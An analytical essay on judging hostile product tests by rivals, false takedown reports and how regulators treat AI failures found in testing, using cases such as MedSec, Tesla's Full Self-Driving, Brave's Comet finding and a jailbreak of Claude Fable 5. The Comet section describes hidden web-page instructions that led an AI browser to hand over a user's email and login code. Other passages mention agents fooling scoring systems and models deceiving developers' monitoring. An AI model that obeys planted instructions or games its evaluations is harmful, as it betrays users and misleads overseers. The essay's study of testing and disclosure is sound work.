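Suppose strangers use an image generator to make sexual pictures of a woman. She then uploads her own photograph, types the same request and gets a similar picture. Her picture is good evidence that the generator lacks a safeguard, and making it does not weaken her claim over the strangers' pictures. But she should not collect damages for each picture she made herself, because she could then increase the award by making more.

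## Whether a rival's motive should count against its tests

When a competitor publishes a damaging test, the product's maker usually replies by pointing out who ran it. Some people think that reply is irrelevant, because if a failure is real, anyone who repeats the test properly will find it too. Rivals also make good testers, because they know where such products tend to break and will pay for weeks of work that no customer would do. If their findings didn't count, a company could dismiss its best-informed critics by showing that they stood to gain.

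Others reply that a tester who profits from a failure has more reason than most to publish selectively, exaggerate small problems and release the results when they will hurt the rival most.

A rival's motive can matter for some claims but not others. Anyone with the product can check whether it fails in a certain way, but claims about how often it fails, its competitors or what the public should do are harder to check and leave a motivated tester more room to exaggerate.

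### A bet against a pacemaker maker

MedSec, a company that studies the security of medical devices, had largely finished assessing several manufacturers' pacemakers and defibrillators when it contacted the investment firm Muddy Waters, according to a copy of Muddy Waters's report posted on Hedge Fund Alpha. Muddy Waters is known for short selling, or betting that a share price will fall. On August 25, 2016, it published MedSec's findings about one manufacturer, St. Jude Medical, and announced that it had bet against the company's shares. MedSec's pay depended partly on the bet, and neither firm had warned St. Jude first.

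The report described attacks that could crash an implanted device or drain its battery. According to Fierce Biotech, Muddy Waters predicted that St. Jude would lose close to half its revenue for about two years. St. Jude's shares fell by as much as 10% that day.

St. Jude called the report false and misleading (Newmarker 2016, *St. Jude, Activist Investor Lock Horns Over Cybersecurity Report*) and later sued both firms for defamation. Within a week, University of Michigan researchers had also found fault with the report (Pressman 2016, *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*). They found that a defibrillator that wasn't plugged in properly produced the same error messages the report had treated as signs of a crash. Muddy Waters answered St. Jude with a video of another crash test. It also published an analysis (reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *St. Jude Medical,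 Inc. (STJ)*) by a former CIA polygrapher who had found signs of deception in the wording of St. Jude's rebuttal, but that isn't evidence about the pacemakers.

Later checks supported MedSec on the main point. That fall a team of outside specialists confirmed some of the flaws, according to one member's account, *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*. Lawyers for Muddy Waters and MedSec had hired the firm that led this work, so the replication also had an interested sponsor. More persuasively, two US agencies confirmed in January 2017 that St. Jude's home transmitter had security flaws. CISA's *ICS Medical Advisory* credits MedSec with finding one that St. Jude itself had validated, and says exploiting it would take a highly skilled attacker. In August 2017 Abbott, which had bought St. Jude, recalled about 465,000 pacemakers for a software update, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory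 specialists. CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* notes that there were no known reports of harm to patients.

MedSec was therefore right that the devices had security holes, but part of its crash evidence was weak. Muddy Waters' forecast was also much too pessimistic. Still, anyone who dismissed the report because of the bet would have missed a real flaw.

The bet against St. Jude probably had its clearest effect on when the flaws were disclosed. A short seller needs the news to surprise investors, so it has little reason to let the company fix the problem first. Patients learned of the flaws more than four months before St. Jude had a fix for the transmitter, and a year before the pacemaker update.

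### Mannequins on a test track

Dan O'Dowd owns Green Hills Software, which makes operating systems for airplanes and cars, so critics see it as a competitor of Tesla, Carscoops reports. In 2022 he ran for the US Senate on a single issue, Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, and spent several million dollars on advertisements attacking it, according to Electrek's *Tesla sends cease and desist to billionaire running smear campaign* (2022). That August his group, the Dawn Project, began a national television campaign with footage of Teslas hitting child-sized mannequins. The group demanded that the US road safety regulator ban the software until Musk proved it safe, Fortune (2022) reported.

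Tesla called the tests "seriously deceptive and likely fraudulent", according to Collision Repair Magazine's *Legally Bombed*. In its letter, the company argued that the testers had not properly activated the software and might have manipulated the footage, and that an insurance industry institute had found the software safe (Washington Examiner's *Tesla demands takedown of videos of cars mowing down child mannequins*).

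The first of those objections was easy to check. A day before the date on Tesla's letter, John (2022) reported on the news site Drive Tesla Canada that raw footage showed the software was active, though he added there was "more to the story". A source's motive can strengthen its evidence as well as weaken it. This finding is more convincing than the same finding from the Dawn Project would have been, because a site for Tesla enthusiasts had little reason to help O'Dowd.

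The footage still didn't show how often a Tesla would fail to stop for a real child on an ordinary street, or whether other cars would do better. Some Tesla owners tried to refute the footage by using their own children as test dummies, according to CarBuzz's *Tesla Furious Over Video Showing FSD Hitting Child-Sized Mannequins*. This was reckless and could prove very little, because a car that hit a child in one of every 100 runs would get through five runs without a collision 95% of the time.

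In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because of how the software behaved at intersections and responded to speed limits. That recall doesn't settle the argument about the mannequins. A neutral laboratory could have done more to settle it by running several makes of car through the same course, probably for much less than O'Dowd spent on advertisements.

### Brave's report on Comet

In July 2025 the browser maker Brave was developing an AI assistant that could browse websites for its users. To compare designs, Brave's engineers examined Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes how instructions hidden in a web page could make Comet hand over a user's email address and a one-time login code when the user had asked only for a summary.

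Brave reported the flaw to its competitor Perplexity on July 25. Perplexity made a first fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete. On August 13 the flaw appeared to be fixed, and Brave published its report a week later. Further testing then showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack. Brave's only known mistake was believing for a while that the fix had worked. Perplexity told CNET that it had patched the flaw, according to SQ Magazine.

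Willison (2025), an independent programmer who writes about AI security, agreed that Comet had "security holes you can drive a truck through". He was judging Brave's demonstration and does not appear to have repeated it. But other researchers reported a different attack on Comet, and Perplexity allegedly answered that it saw "no security impact", according to PPC Land. Since people outside Brave also found Comet vulnerable, it is hard to attribute Brave's finding to its motives.

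Brave's report was good evidence that Comet was unsafe, but no evidence that Brave's own assistant would be safer, because Brave never claimed to have attacked it in the same way. Sahib later wrote in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that further tests had shown the whole industry to be at severe risk. That conclusion is more believable because it is less useful for selling Brave's browser than a claim that Perplexity alone was careless.

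### Amazon's report on Fable 5

Sometimes a tester's interests are unclear. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Two nights later, Amazon called Trump administration officials and shared a report on how it had jailbroken the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next day the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. A source told Reuters that Amazon's chief executive was among several technology leaders who had raised concerns that week (The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026)).

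Amazon develops competing models, so it might gain from Anthropic's trouble. But it is also a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud business, so the shutdown could cost it money. No one could tell whether the jailbreak was dangerous by guessing which interest mattered more to Amazon.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to fix flaws in a particular piece of software. It said a demonstration it had seen found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. More than 40 security specialists also said in a letter that other leading models had the same issue, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

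One of them, Katie Moussouris, read the report because Anthropic gave it to her. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that she found the jailbreak easy but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Anthropic had chosen its reviewer, so her opinion needed checking as much as Amazon's did. The claim about other models was easier to test. Anthropic later reported that GPT-5.5, its own Claude Opus 4.8 and China's Kimi K2.7 all found the same core vulnerabilities. Kimi also matched Fable 5 in the one demonstration that involved exploiting a flaw, according to the Chinese site TMTPost's *Anthropic将Kimi K2.7与Opus 4.8、GPT-5.5纳入同场安全测试*. If so, barring foreigners from Fable 5 denied them very little that they couldn't get from a Chinese model.

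The government lifted the restrictions on June 30. By then Anthropic had built a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests (Poireault 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris had argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. The 99% figure counts against her first claim, though the extra false alarms support her second.

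Amazon and Anthropic agreed that the jailbreak worked but disagreed about how much it mattered. They have since worked with Microsoft, Google and others to develop a scale that would score a jailbreak on four measures: how much capability it adds, how broadly it does so, how easily attackers could use it and how easily they could discover it (Quartz (2026)). A single label such as "serious" would hide differences between these measures. According to Anthropic, for example, Amazon's jailbreak was very easy to use but added almost no capability.

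Anthropic has also accused two competitors, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of sending sensitive user data to Claude models. China's internet regulator is investigating both companies following the accusation, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The accusation probably rests on Anthropic's own records. If so, outsiders cannot check it by repeating a test, and someone without a stake in the result would have to inspect the records.

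### The Kaspersky allegation

A rival could also use its skills to make a product fail for real customers. In August 2015 Reuters reported that two former employees had accused Kaspersky Lab, the Russian antivirus company, of doing this for more than a decade. They alleged that it had secretly fed doctored samples into the industry's shared databases so that competitors' programs would treat harmless files as viruses. Kaspersky denied running any such campaign and said it had been a victim of similar tricks.

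The accusation against Kaspersky came from people Reuters did not name, and it remains unproved. Kaspersky had openly run a milder experiment in 2010, labelling some harmless files as malicious to show that other companies would copy its verdicts. That experiment exposed a real weakness. A secret campaign on the scale alleged would have exploited the same weakness, but customers would have lost working files and nobody could have questioned the tester.

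### Rules that limit the tester's choices

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, faces the same suspicion as Brave because many of its targets compete with Google. It answers with a fixed timetable, which it also applies to Google's products. A company normally has 90 days to fix a flaw before Project Zero publishes the details. If the company fixes it in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. Under that timetable, Brave would have published its Comet findings around September 12 instead of August 20.

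A fixed disclosure deadline can still cause harm. In January 2015 Google's Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix, and Microsoft complained that this felt like a "gotcha". The next month Google added a 14-day grace period for fixes that were nearly ready. The deadline stops Google from choosing the most damaging day to publish, but Google can still choose which products to examine.

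OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with the problem of rival motives by running their own safety tests on each other's public models and publishing the results in August 2025. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well behaved overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but got more wrong. Both companies thus published something unflattering about themselves. But rivals who can embarrass each other may also agree to be gentle, and each company knew its own models better than the other's.

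An outside tester can give every company the same test. In December 2026 the safety firm Gray Swan began publishing comparisons of leading models, including how often they cheat on tasks by fooling the scoring system. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan sells its services to AI developers, so it has commercial interests too. But a tester that gives every model the same scenarios has fewer ways to favor one of them than a rival that chooses both the target and the test.

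### What a rival may say in an advertisement

The Lanham Act, a US federal law, lets a company sue over false or misleading statements of fact in commercial advertising, including a competitor's statements about the company's own products. The company must show that the statement is likely to deceive customers, that it matters to their decisions, and that it is likely to reduce the company's sales or harm its reputation.

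A company that sues a rival over an advertisement must normally prove that the advertised claim is false. If the advertisement says that tests prove the claim, however, the company need only show that the tests do not prove it. In *Castrol v. Quaker State* (1992), Quaker State had advertised that tests proved its motor oil protected engines better than other leading oils. The tests did show that its oil reached engine parts faster after the engine started. But oil left over from the previous drive was already protecting those parts, so an appeals court upheld an order against the claim.

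This rule puts a developer at risk if it advertises that "tests prove our chatbot is safer". If the testers gave the rival's chatbot 50 attempts at each question and the developer's only one, the rival could win without proving that its chatbot is equally safe.

Courts give more freedom to published science. In *ONY v. Cornerstone* (2013), a drug maker sued for false advertising over a journal article that a competitor had sponsored. The appeals court held that sponsorship alone did not make the article false advertising. It also held that scientists' conclusions on an unsettled question were not grounds for such a suit if the scientists had not faked their data and had described their data and methods accurately.

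A company can also sue for product disparagement, meaning a false statement that damages the sale of its goods. It generally has to prove that it lost money and that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. A motive to do harm doesn't prove either. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), a libel case, the Supreme Court held that a newspaper's wish to help a candidate or sell more copies could not by itself show recklessness, although a court could weigh it with other evidence.

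### Contracts that forbid testing

Some companies use contracts to try to stop hostile tests. After David DeWitt, a computer scientist, published an unflattering comparison of databases in 1983, Oracle and other vendors began to forbid customers from publishing performance tests without permission. But in 2003 a New York court stopped the antivirus company Network Associates from telling customers they needed its consent to publish reviews or test results.

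AI companies' terms more often forbid customers from using a model to build a competing one. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in the summer of 2025 for allegedly breaking its terms, but said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. That exception matters because a strict ban mostly stops honest rivals, while a dishonest one can open an account under another name and then has a reason to hide how it ran the test. A tester that breaks a contract may lose its account or have to pay damages, but the breach does not make its result false.

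### Complaining to the government

American law gives companies far more freedom when they take a complaint about a rival to the government. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt trucking companies and made much of it look like the work of independent groups. The Supreme Court held that this did not break antitrust law, even if the railroads wanted to destroy their competitors. This decision and a 1965 case involving a miners' union gave Noerr-Pennington immunity its name.

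The immunity does not cover a sham, in which a company uses the government's procedures themselves to harm a competitor and doesn't care about the outcome. The Supreme Court set out a two-part test for sham lawsuits in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993). A court first asks whether the suit was so baseless that no reasonable person could expect to win it. The court considers the company's motive only if the suit was that baseless.

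A developer that shows officials a working jailbreak of a rival's model, hoping they will act, would therefore probably be safe from an antitrust claim, even if it also wanted to win the rival's customers. A developer that kept filing baseless complaints to tie up the rival's staff might not be safe from such a claim. The immunity protects appeals to government, so it would not ordinarily cover a false complaint to a private app store.

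### What a known motive should change

Courts deciding whether a lawsuit is a sham consider its merits before its motive, which is also a sensible way to judge a hostile product test. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose one product in five has a particular serious failure. A disinterested tester reports it for 90% of the products that have it and, by mistake, for 2% of those that don't. A rival reports it for 95% of the products that have it and 30% of those that don't, because it reads ambiguous results as failures. About 92% of the disinterested tester's reports of the failure will be correct, but only 44% of the rival's.

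If the disinterested tester repeats one of the rival's tests and also finds the failure, the chance that the rival was right rises to 97%, making its report more reliable than an unchecked one from a disinterested tester. This assumes that the disinterested tester does not copy the rival's mistakes, for example by using the same faulty program to grade the replies.

A known motive is therefore a good reason to ask for more before believing a report. The tester should disclose who paid for the work and what they stand to gain, as Muddy Waters did when it announced its bet. It should also report every attempt, including those that produced no failure, and say whether it put its own product through the same test. Someone paid by neither side should then repeat the test, with access to the same version of the model. If the target refuses that access, its complaints about its rival's motives should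 carry little weight, since it has an interest in the result too.

Once an independent tester has replicated a failure, the first tester's motive no longer matters to whether the failure is real. But the replication doesn't support the first tester's other claims. When US officials confirmed the flaws in St. Jude's transmitter, they did not make the predicted loss of half the company's revenue any more likely.

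## Bad-faith reports to platforms

A bad-faith report is a complaint made to harm its target by someone who knows it is false or does not care whether it is true. A rival that reports a real failure is not acting in bad faith, even if it does so to win customers. A company that wants to hurt a rival quickly may do better complaining to a platform than to a court or a government, because a platform can take a product down before anyone has checked the complaint. Websites and online marketplaces have handled complaints of this kind for decades, and some people have abused the process for nearly as long.

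### From notice to appeal

The best-documented procedure is notice and takedown in US copyright law. Under section 512, a website that hosts users' material can avoid paying damages for their infringements if, among other things, it promptly removes what a valid notice identifies. The sender must identify the work and the copy, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized.

The platform then decides which notices to reject, query or act on. If a notice passes, YouTube removes the video, but the uploader can send a counter-notice claiming a right to use the material. If YouTube accepts the counter-notice, it restores the video unless the complainant shows within 10 business days that it has gone to court. YouTube leaves disputes over who owns a work to the courts.

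Removing reported material is usually safer for a platform than leaving it up. Leaving infringing material up can lead to damages of up to $150,000 per work, while removing legitimate material by mistake seldom harms the platform much. Goldman (2026), in *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?*, adds that the uploader gets no warning and that platforms have no legal duty to honor a counter-notice. Amazon has a different reason to act before it investigates, because a product that customers report as dangerous may injure someone in the meantime.

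Sending a report takes almost no effort. According to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*, Google Search processed over five billion copyright removal requests in 2025, or about 160 a second, which is far too many for people to review individually. Many of the requests were for pages that Google had never indexed.

### False notices and staged fires

In 2023 Google sued two men who appeared to have links to websites selling printed T-shirts. Google (2023) alleged that they had used at least 65 accounts to send false copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, in order to remove competing sellers from its search results. Search Engine Land's *Google Search goes after fraudulent and manipulative DMCA takedown requests* reports that Google suspected notices against another 500,000 addresses were also false.

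The men never appeared in court, so Google won a default judgment in September 2024 and nobody tested its figures at trial. TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns* reports that the court barred the men from sending false notices or opening new Google accounts. They may be able to evade the ban on new accounts easily, since they had already used 65.

*Fraudulent Tactics on Amazon Marketplace* (Schneier, 2018) quotes a report that Amazon sellers would buy a rival's product, set it on fire and post a picture in the reviews, claiming it had exploded. According to Longreads, this started after hoverboards began exploding in 2016 and Amazon became more vigilant about safety claims. Amazon's faster response to genuine complaints also made false ones more effective. Neither account gives the number of staged fires.

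In 2020 US prosecutors charged six people with a scheme to bribe Amazon staff to help some sellers and hurt others. Digital Commerce 360 reported that clients could pay $5,000 for a "takedown", in which consultants bought a competitor's product and left feedback that they knew would get it suspended. One defendant, Hadis Nuhanovic, was sentenced to 20 months in prison. He and others had also used a false intellectual property complaint to get a competitor suspended, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Amazon seller and consultant sentenced to 20 months in prison*. But he pleaded guilty to a conspiracy involving bribery and to filing a false tax return, so his sentence does not show that prosecutors would pursue someone who only lied in a complaint.

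Some campaigns rely on the volume of reports instead. Meta (2021) removed a network in Vietnam that had filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of false complaints against activists and government critics. Facebook's *Taking Action Against Hackers in Bangladesh and Vietnam* (2020) describes two groups in Bangladesh that reported people for invented violations ranging from nudity to terrorism. A thousand complaints from one campaign are therefore no better evidence than a single complaint, much as a thousand transcripts from one prompt are no better evidence than a single transcript.

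In September 2026, extortionists were also using false copyright complaints to get Instagram accounts suspended, then demanding money to withdraw the complaints. One creator with more than 1.5 million followers paid $50 to get his account back, according to The News International's *Instagram creators hit by new fake copyright strike scam* (2026).

YouTube has published the most useful figures on how common such abuse is. In the second half of 2023, its reviewers rejected 6.17% of the removal requests sent through its public web form as likely false claims of ownership. The share was still over 6% in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. These figures count only what the reviewers caught. YouTube granted 86.3% of the 2023 requests, and nobody knows how many of those were false.

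### Why section 512(f) rarely succeeds

Section 512(f) of the copyright statute is supposed to deter false notices. Anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing must pay the resulting damages and legal fees. *Lenz v. Universal* (2016) concerned a home video of a child dancing to a Prince song. In that case, a federal appeals court held that senders must consider fair use before sending a notice, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. But courts have generally excused senders who sincerely believed the material was infringing, even if that belief was unreasonable.

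A 2026 ruling in Massachusetts shows how little checking a sender may have to do before filing a copyright notice. In September 2023 a public access television station sent YouTube three notices about 15 videos by Channel 781, a volunteer news group that had used clips of city meetings. YouTube disabled the group's whole channel days before a local election. The station's employee had read about fair use and watched a short video on it, and the court accepted that he sincerely thought most of the clips he had examined were infringing. It ruled for the station, though it said it "would have reached the opposite conclusion" on fair use. This account comes from EFF, which represented Channel 781 and plans to appeal.

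Courts also disagree about whether section 512(f) covers false claims of ownership. *Copyright Takedown Notices May Be Affecting Your Washing Machine Options* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the court in *Ningbo Yituo v. GoPlus* held that it does not. But *It Takes a Lot for 512(f) Claims to Survive* (Goldman, 2026) notes that in 2024 a Michigan court had found a violation because the senders owned no copyright in the material. If the GoPlus ruling is right, section 512(f) does not cover the abuse that YouTube's reviewers found in 6% of requests. Senders declare under penalty of perjury that they own the copyright or represent the owner, but Goldman says that nobody has ever been prosecuted for lying about it.

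Plaintiffs who sue over bad-faith copyright notices tend to win only when the sender admits wrongdoing or doesn't defend the case. In a case brought by the game company Bungie, the sender admitted that he had no authority to send the notices and had "gravely messed up", according to *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases*. In another case, a group called Straight Pride UK had used a copyright notice to remove a post about it by the student journalist Oliver Hotham. The group never defended the case, and Hotham and the blogging company Automattic won about $25,000, mostly in legal fees.

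Section 512(f) applies only to copyright notices, so it would not cover a false report to an app store that a chatbot is dangerous, but other laws might. A company that legally resold Sugar Bear vitamins lost its Amazon listings when the brand's owner reported the vitamins as counterfeit and unsafe. A court found that the report could support a false advertising claim, according to Wolf Greenfield's *Takedown Notice Falsely Alleging Counterfeiting Is Adequate Basis for False Advertising Claim*.

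### Appeals, suspensions and trusted flaggers

A counter-notice can restore the target's material, but it does not punish the complainant. In 2025 uploaders contested 9.9% of the removals made through YouTube's web form, or about 267,000. Most counter-notices probably fail. Of those that followed removals in the second half of 2023, YouTube forwarded 21.4% to the complainant and rejected 75.8%, some because the uploader thought crediting the owner was enough. Fewer than 1% ended in a lawsuit, so if YouTube forwards a counter-notice, the uploader will usually get the video back. But a wait of 10 business days is long just before an election or in the week of a product launch, and the uploader must give an address that the complainant could use to sue.

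The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions and hear appeals. Users contested 165 million decisions in the act's first two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, according to *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). That figure does not measure bad-faith reporting, because platforms make many moderation decisions without receiving a complaint. Users can also appeal to independent bodies. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, covers six services, all social media or video platforms, according to its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026).

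Article 23 of the act requires platforms to warn anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded notices, and then to stop processing that person's notices for a reasonable period. The platform must consider how many unfounded notices the person sent, what share of their notices these were, how serious the consequences were and, where possible, what the person intended. This should work against a persistent complainant who uses one name, but it does little about a single false report that does great damage or a campaign in which a thousand accounts each complain once.

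Article 22 instead gives priority to reporters with a good record. National authorities appoint expert organizations as trusted flaggers, and platforms must handle their notices first but need not agree with them. France's first trusted flagger was the child protection charity e-Enfance, whose *Transparency Report 2025* (2026) covers its work that year. A trusted flagger that sends too many inaccurate notices can lose its status.

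YouTube's experience suggests that carefully choosing who can file reports reduces abuse. Its reviewers judged 6.17% of requests through the public form to be abusive, compared with 0.96% through a tool with limited access and almost none through the form for large rightsholders. Trusted users still make mistakes. Content ID, YouTube's automated matching system, is open to only a few thousand approved rightsholders, but uploaders who disputed its claims in 2025 won 67% of the time, sometimes because the rightsholder did not reply.

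### What a reporter's record is worth

Suppose a platform tests every report by trying to reproduce the problem. The test confirms 95% of genuine reports and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones. If a share b of a source's reports are genuine, the probability that a confirmed report is genuine is

0.95b / (0.95b + 0.05(1 − b)).

If only 10% of a source's 1,000 reports are genuine, the test confirms 95 of the 100 genuine reports and 45 of the 900 false ones, so a confirmed report has a 68% chance of being genuine (95 of 140). If 70% are genuine, the test confirms 665 of the 700 genuine reports and 15 of the 300 false ones, and the chance rises to 98%.

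An unchecked report from the better source is thus slightly more credible than a confirmed report from the worse one. As with a rival's test, independent repetition can make up for a poor record. A second confirmation raises the probability that the worse source's report is genuine from 0.68 to about 0.98. A second test is also worthwhile when the first fails to confirm a report from the better source, because 11% of such reports are genuine, compared with 0.6% for the worse source.

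A platform can use the same numbers to decide whether to remove something before testing it. If a source is right 10% of the time, removing first makes sense only if waiting on a genuine report would do more than nine times as much harm as removing something because of a false one. If a source is right 70% of the time, removing first makes sense even if waiting would do only half as much harm as a mistaken removal.

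Reporters can manipulate their track records, however. A saboteur could send a dozen accurate reports and then a false one, or escape a bad record by opening a new account. Track records are therefore most useful when the platform knows who the reporters are.

### When the reported failure is real

Unlike a false takedown notice, which alleges a violation that did not occur, a bad-faith report of an elicited failure describes something the model did, unless someone forged the transcript. The report is more likely to be false about how often the model fails, how much effort the failure took or whether other models do the same. A test that reproduces the failure therefore leaves much of the dispute open.

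The staged fires are a closer comparison, because the product did burn, although the seller had set it on fire. A tester could do something similar by secretly adding instructions that tell a chatbot to be abusive, then reporting its reply as an ordinary answer. Repeating the user's messages from a fresh account would expose that trick, but not a tester who made 10,000 attempts and reported one. The platform should therefore require anyone filing a report to state how many attempts they made, because a false answer would then be a provable lie.

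If a model fails on 1% of attempts, a platform trying to reproduce a reported failure needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. If a program grades those 300 replies, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one harmless reply in 5,800 to keep the chance of falsely confirming the report down to 5%. A person should therefore read whatever the program flags.

An app store has the least information for judging a report. Its reviewers can try the app, but they cannot see the developer's logs, and the model may have changed since the report. Removing the app is also the bluntest remedy, because it punishes every user for a failure that may affect very few. Unless the alleged harm is severe, the store would do better to repeat the test itself and send the report to the developer with a short deadline.

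A model host is a website, such as Hugging Face, from which people can download models. The host can test the exact file the report describes, and so can anyone else, which makes a false report easier to expose. Removing the file does not delete the copies people have already downloaded. A day's delay in removing a popular model therefore changes little, and the host can usually test it first.

A developer can check its own logs and add a filter without withdrawing the product, so a false report does it less damage. The greater danger is probably that developers dismiss true reports. A video site is usually safest if it believes a complaint, but a developer may find it easier to ignore one, as xAI apparently did for two months with the Grok flaw that leaked users' chats.

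Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove sexual images of real people, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The short deadline makes sense because the harm grows with every copy. But the act has no counterpart to section 512(f) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, so false requests can be punished only under other laws.

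### Protecting honest testers

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a better way to report flaws in general-purpose AI. Testers would follow agreed rules of conduct and describe each flaw on a standard form, which covers the system's version, the circumstances, the policy it violates and how to reproduce it. Developers would run disclosure programs that accept many kinds of flaw, not only conventional security holes, and would promise not to take legal action against testers who follow the rules. A coordinating body would pass each report to every company it might affect, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others.

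The standard form would make reports easier to compare and quicker to test. The coordinating body could also track each reporter's record across companies, and would have less reason than a developer to dismiss an embarrassing report. It would need strict rules about who sees a report before the flaw is fixed, since a shared store of working jailbreaks would be valuable to criminals.

Testers have patchy legal protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, and it is unclear whether coaxing a chatbot into racist remarks counts as security research. Copyright law has an exemption for people who bypass digital locks to study security. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a similar exemption for research into AI bias and other harmful outputs,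 partly because the researchers' main problem was companies closing their accounts, which an exemption would not prevent. Some developers promise not to sue testers, but these promises often exclude jailbreaks.

Penalties for bad faith could make this worse. Suppose a tester honestly reports a failure that occurs on 1% of attempts. If the developer tries the prompt 20 times, there is an 82% chance that it will see no failure. If the tester sends five such reports, there is a 37% chance that the developer will confirm none of them. A rule that treated unconfirmed reports as unfounded might then suspend a tester who had been right every time. Testers who look for rare failures would be most at risk, although they are the ones whose help developers need most.

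A company should also not be the only judge of whether its critics acted in bad faith, because it benefits if they stop. Penalties should require proof of a deliberate lie, such as an edited transcript or a false count of attempts. Courts have applied a similar standard to copyright takedown notices under section 512(f), and many careless senders avoid penalties as a result. This does more harm in copyright, where a careless notice can get someone's work taken down within hours, than in a system where the developer tests a report before acting on it.

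## How regulators treat failures found by testing

A regulator who receives a transcript of a misbehaving model has to find a law that covers the behavior. Lawmakers want developers to provoke failures in their own models, so they have a reason not to punish companies for failures found in testing. They also want to hear about real accidents. The European Union, California, New York and Texas separate tests from accidents in different ways, but the two can overlap. In 2026, several models attacked real companies during testing.

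### Four laws

| Law | Duty | Penalty | Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models must try to provoke failures, and must report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None based on provocation alone |
| California's SB 53 | Developers must report a failure if it injures someone, causes catastrophic harm or involves certain deception | Up to $1 million per violation, including a missed report | Deception does not count if a test was designed to elicit it |
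| New York's RAISE Act | Same kinds of incident as California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Same as California |
| Texas's TRAIGA | No duty to report | $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, plus daily fines | Another person's misuse, or a violation the company found by testing |

The EU's AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behavior or from interaction with other systems. The last part of that definition probably covers many prompt injections. Makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must assess the risks of such misuse. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it until as late as December 2027 for most of these systems.

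Chatbots more often fall under the act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to carry out and document adversarial testing, which makes this the only one of the four laws that expressly orders companies to provoke failures. The same developers must report serious incidents. An incident is serious only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

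- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A tester who gets an assistant to produce a recipe for poison and does nothing further has caused none of these harms. But if the tester makes the assistant leak a stranger's medical records, that may be a breach of fundamental rights, even though the tester arranged it.

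The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission about the developer and include information it gathered itself, so its adversarial tests of the model can start a case.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three of them require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

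The fourth kind of incident can occur without anyone being harmed. It occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

That exclusion is sensible. Without it, a developer that ran a deception test 1,000 times and was deceived by the model in 5% of the runs might have 50 incidents to report, which would give it a reason to test less. The exclusion is also narrow, because it does not apply to the other three kinds of incident. A developer could not use it to avoid reporting a death caused by a test.

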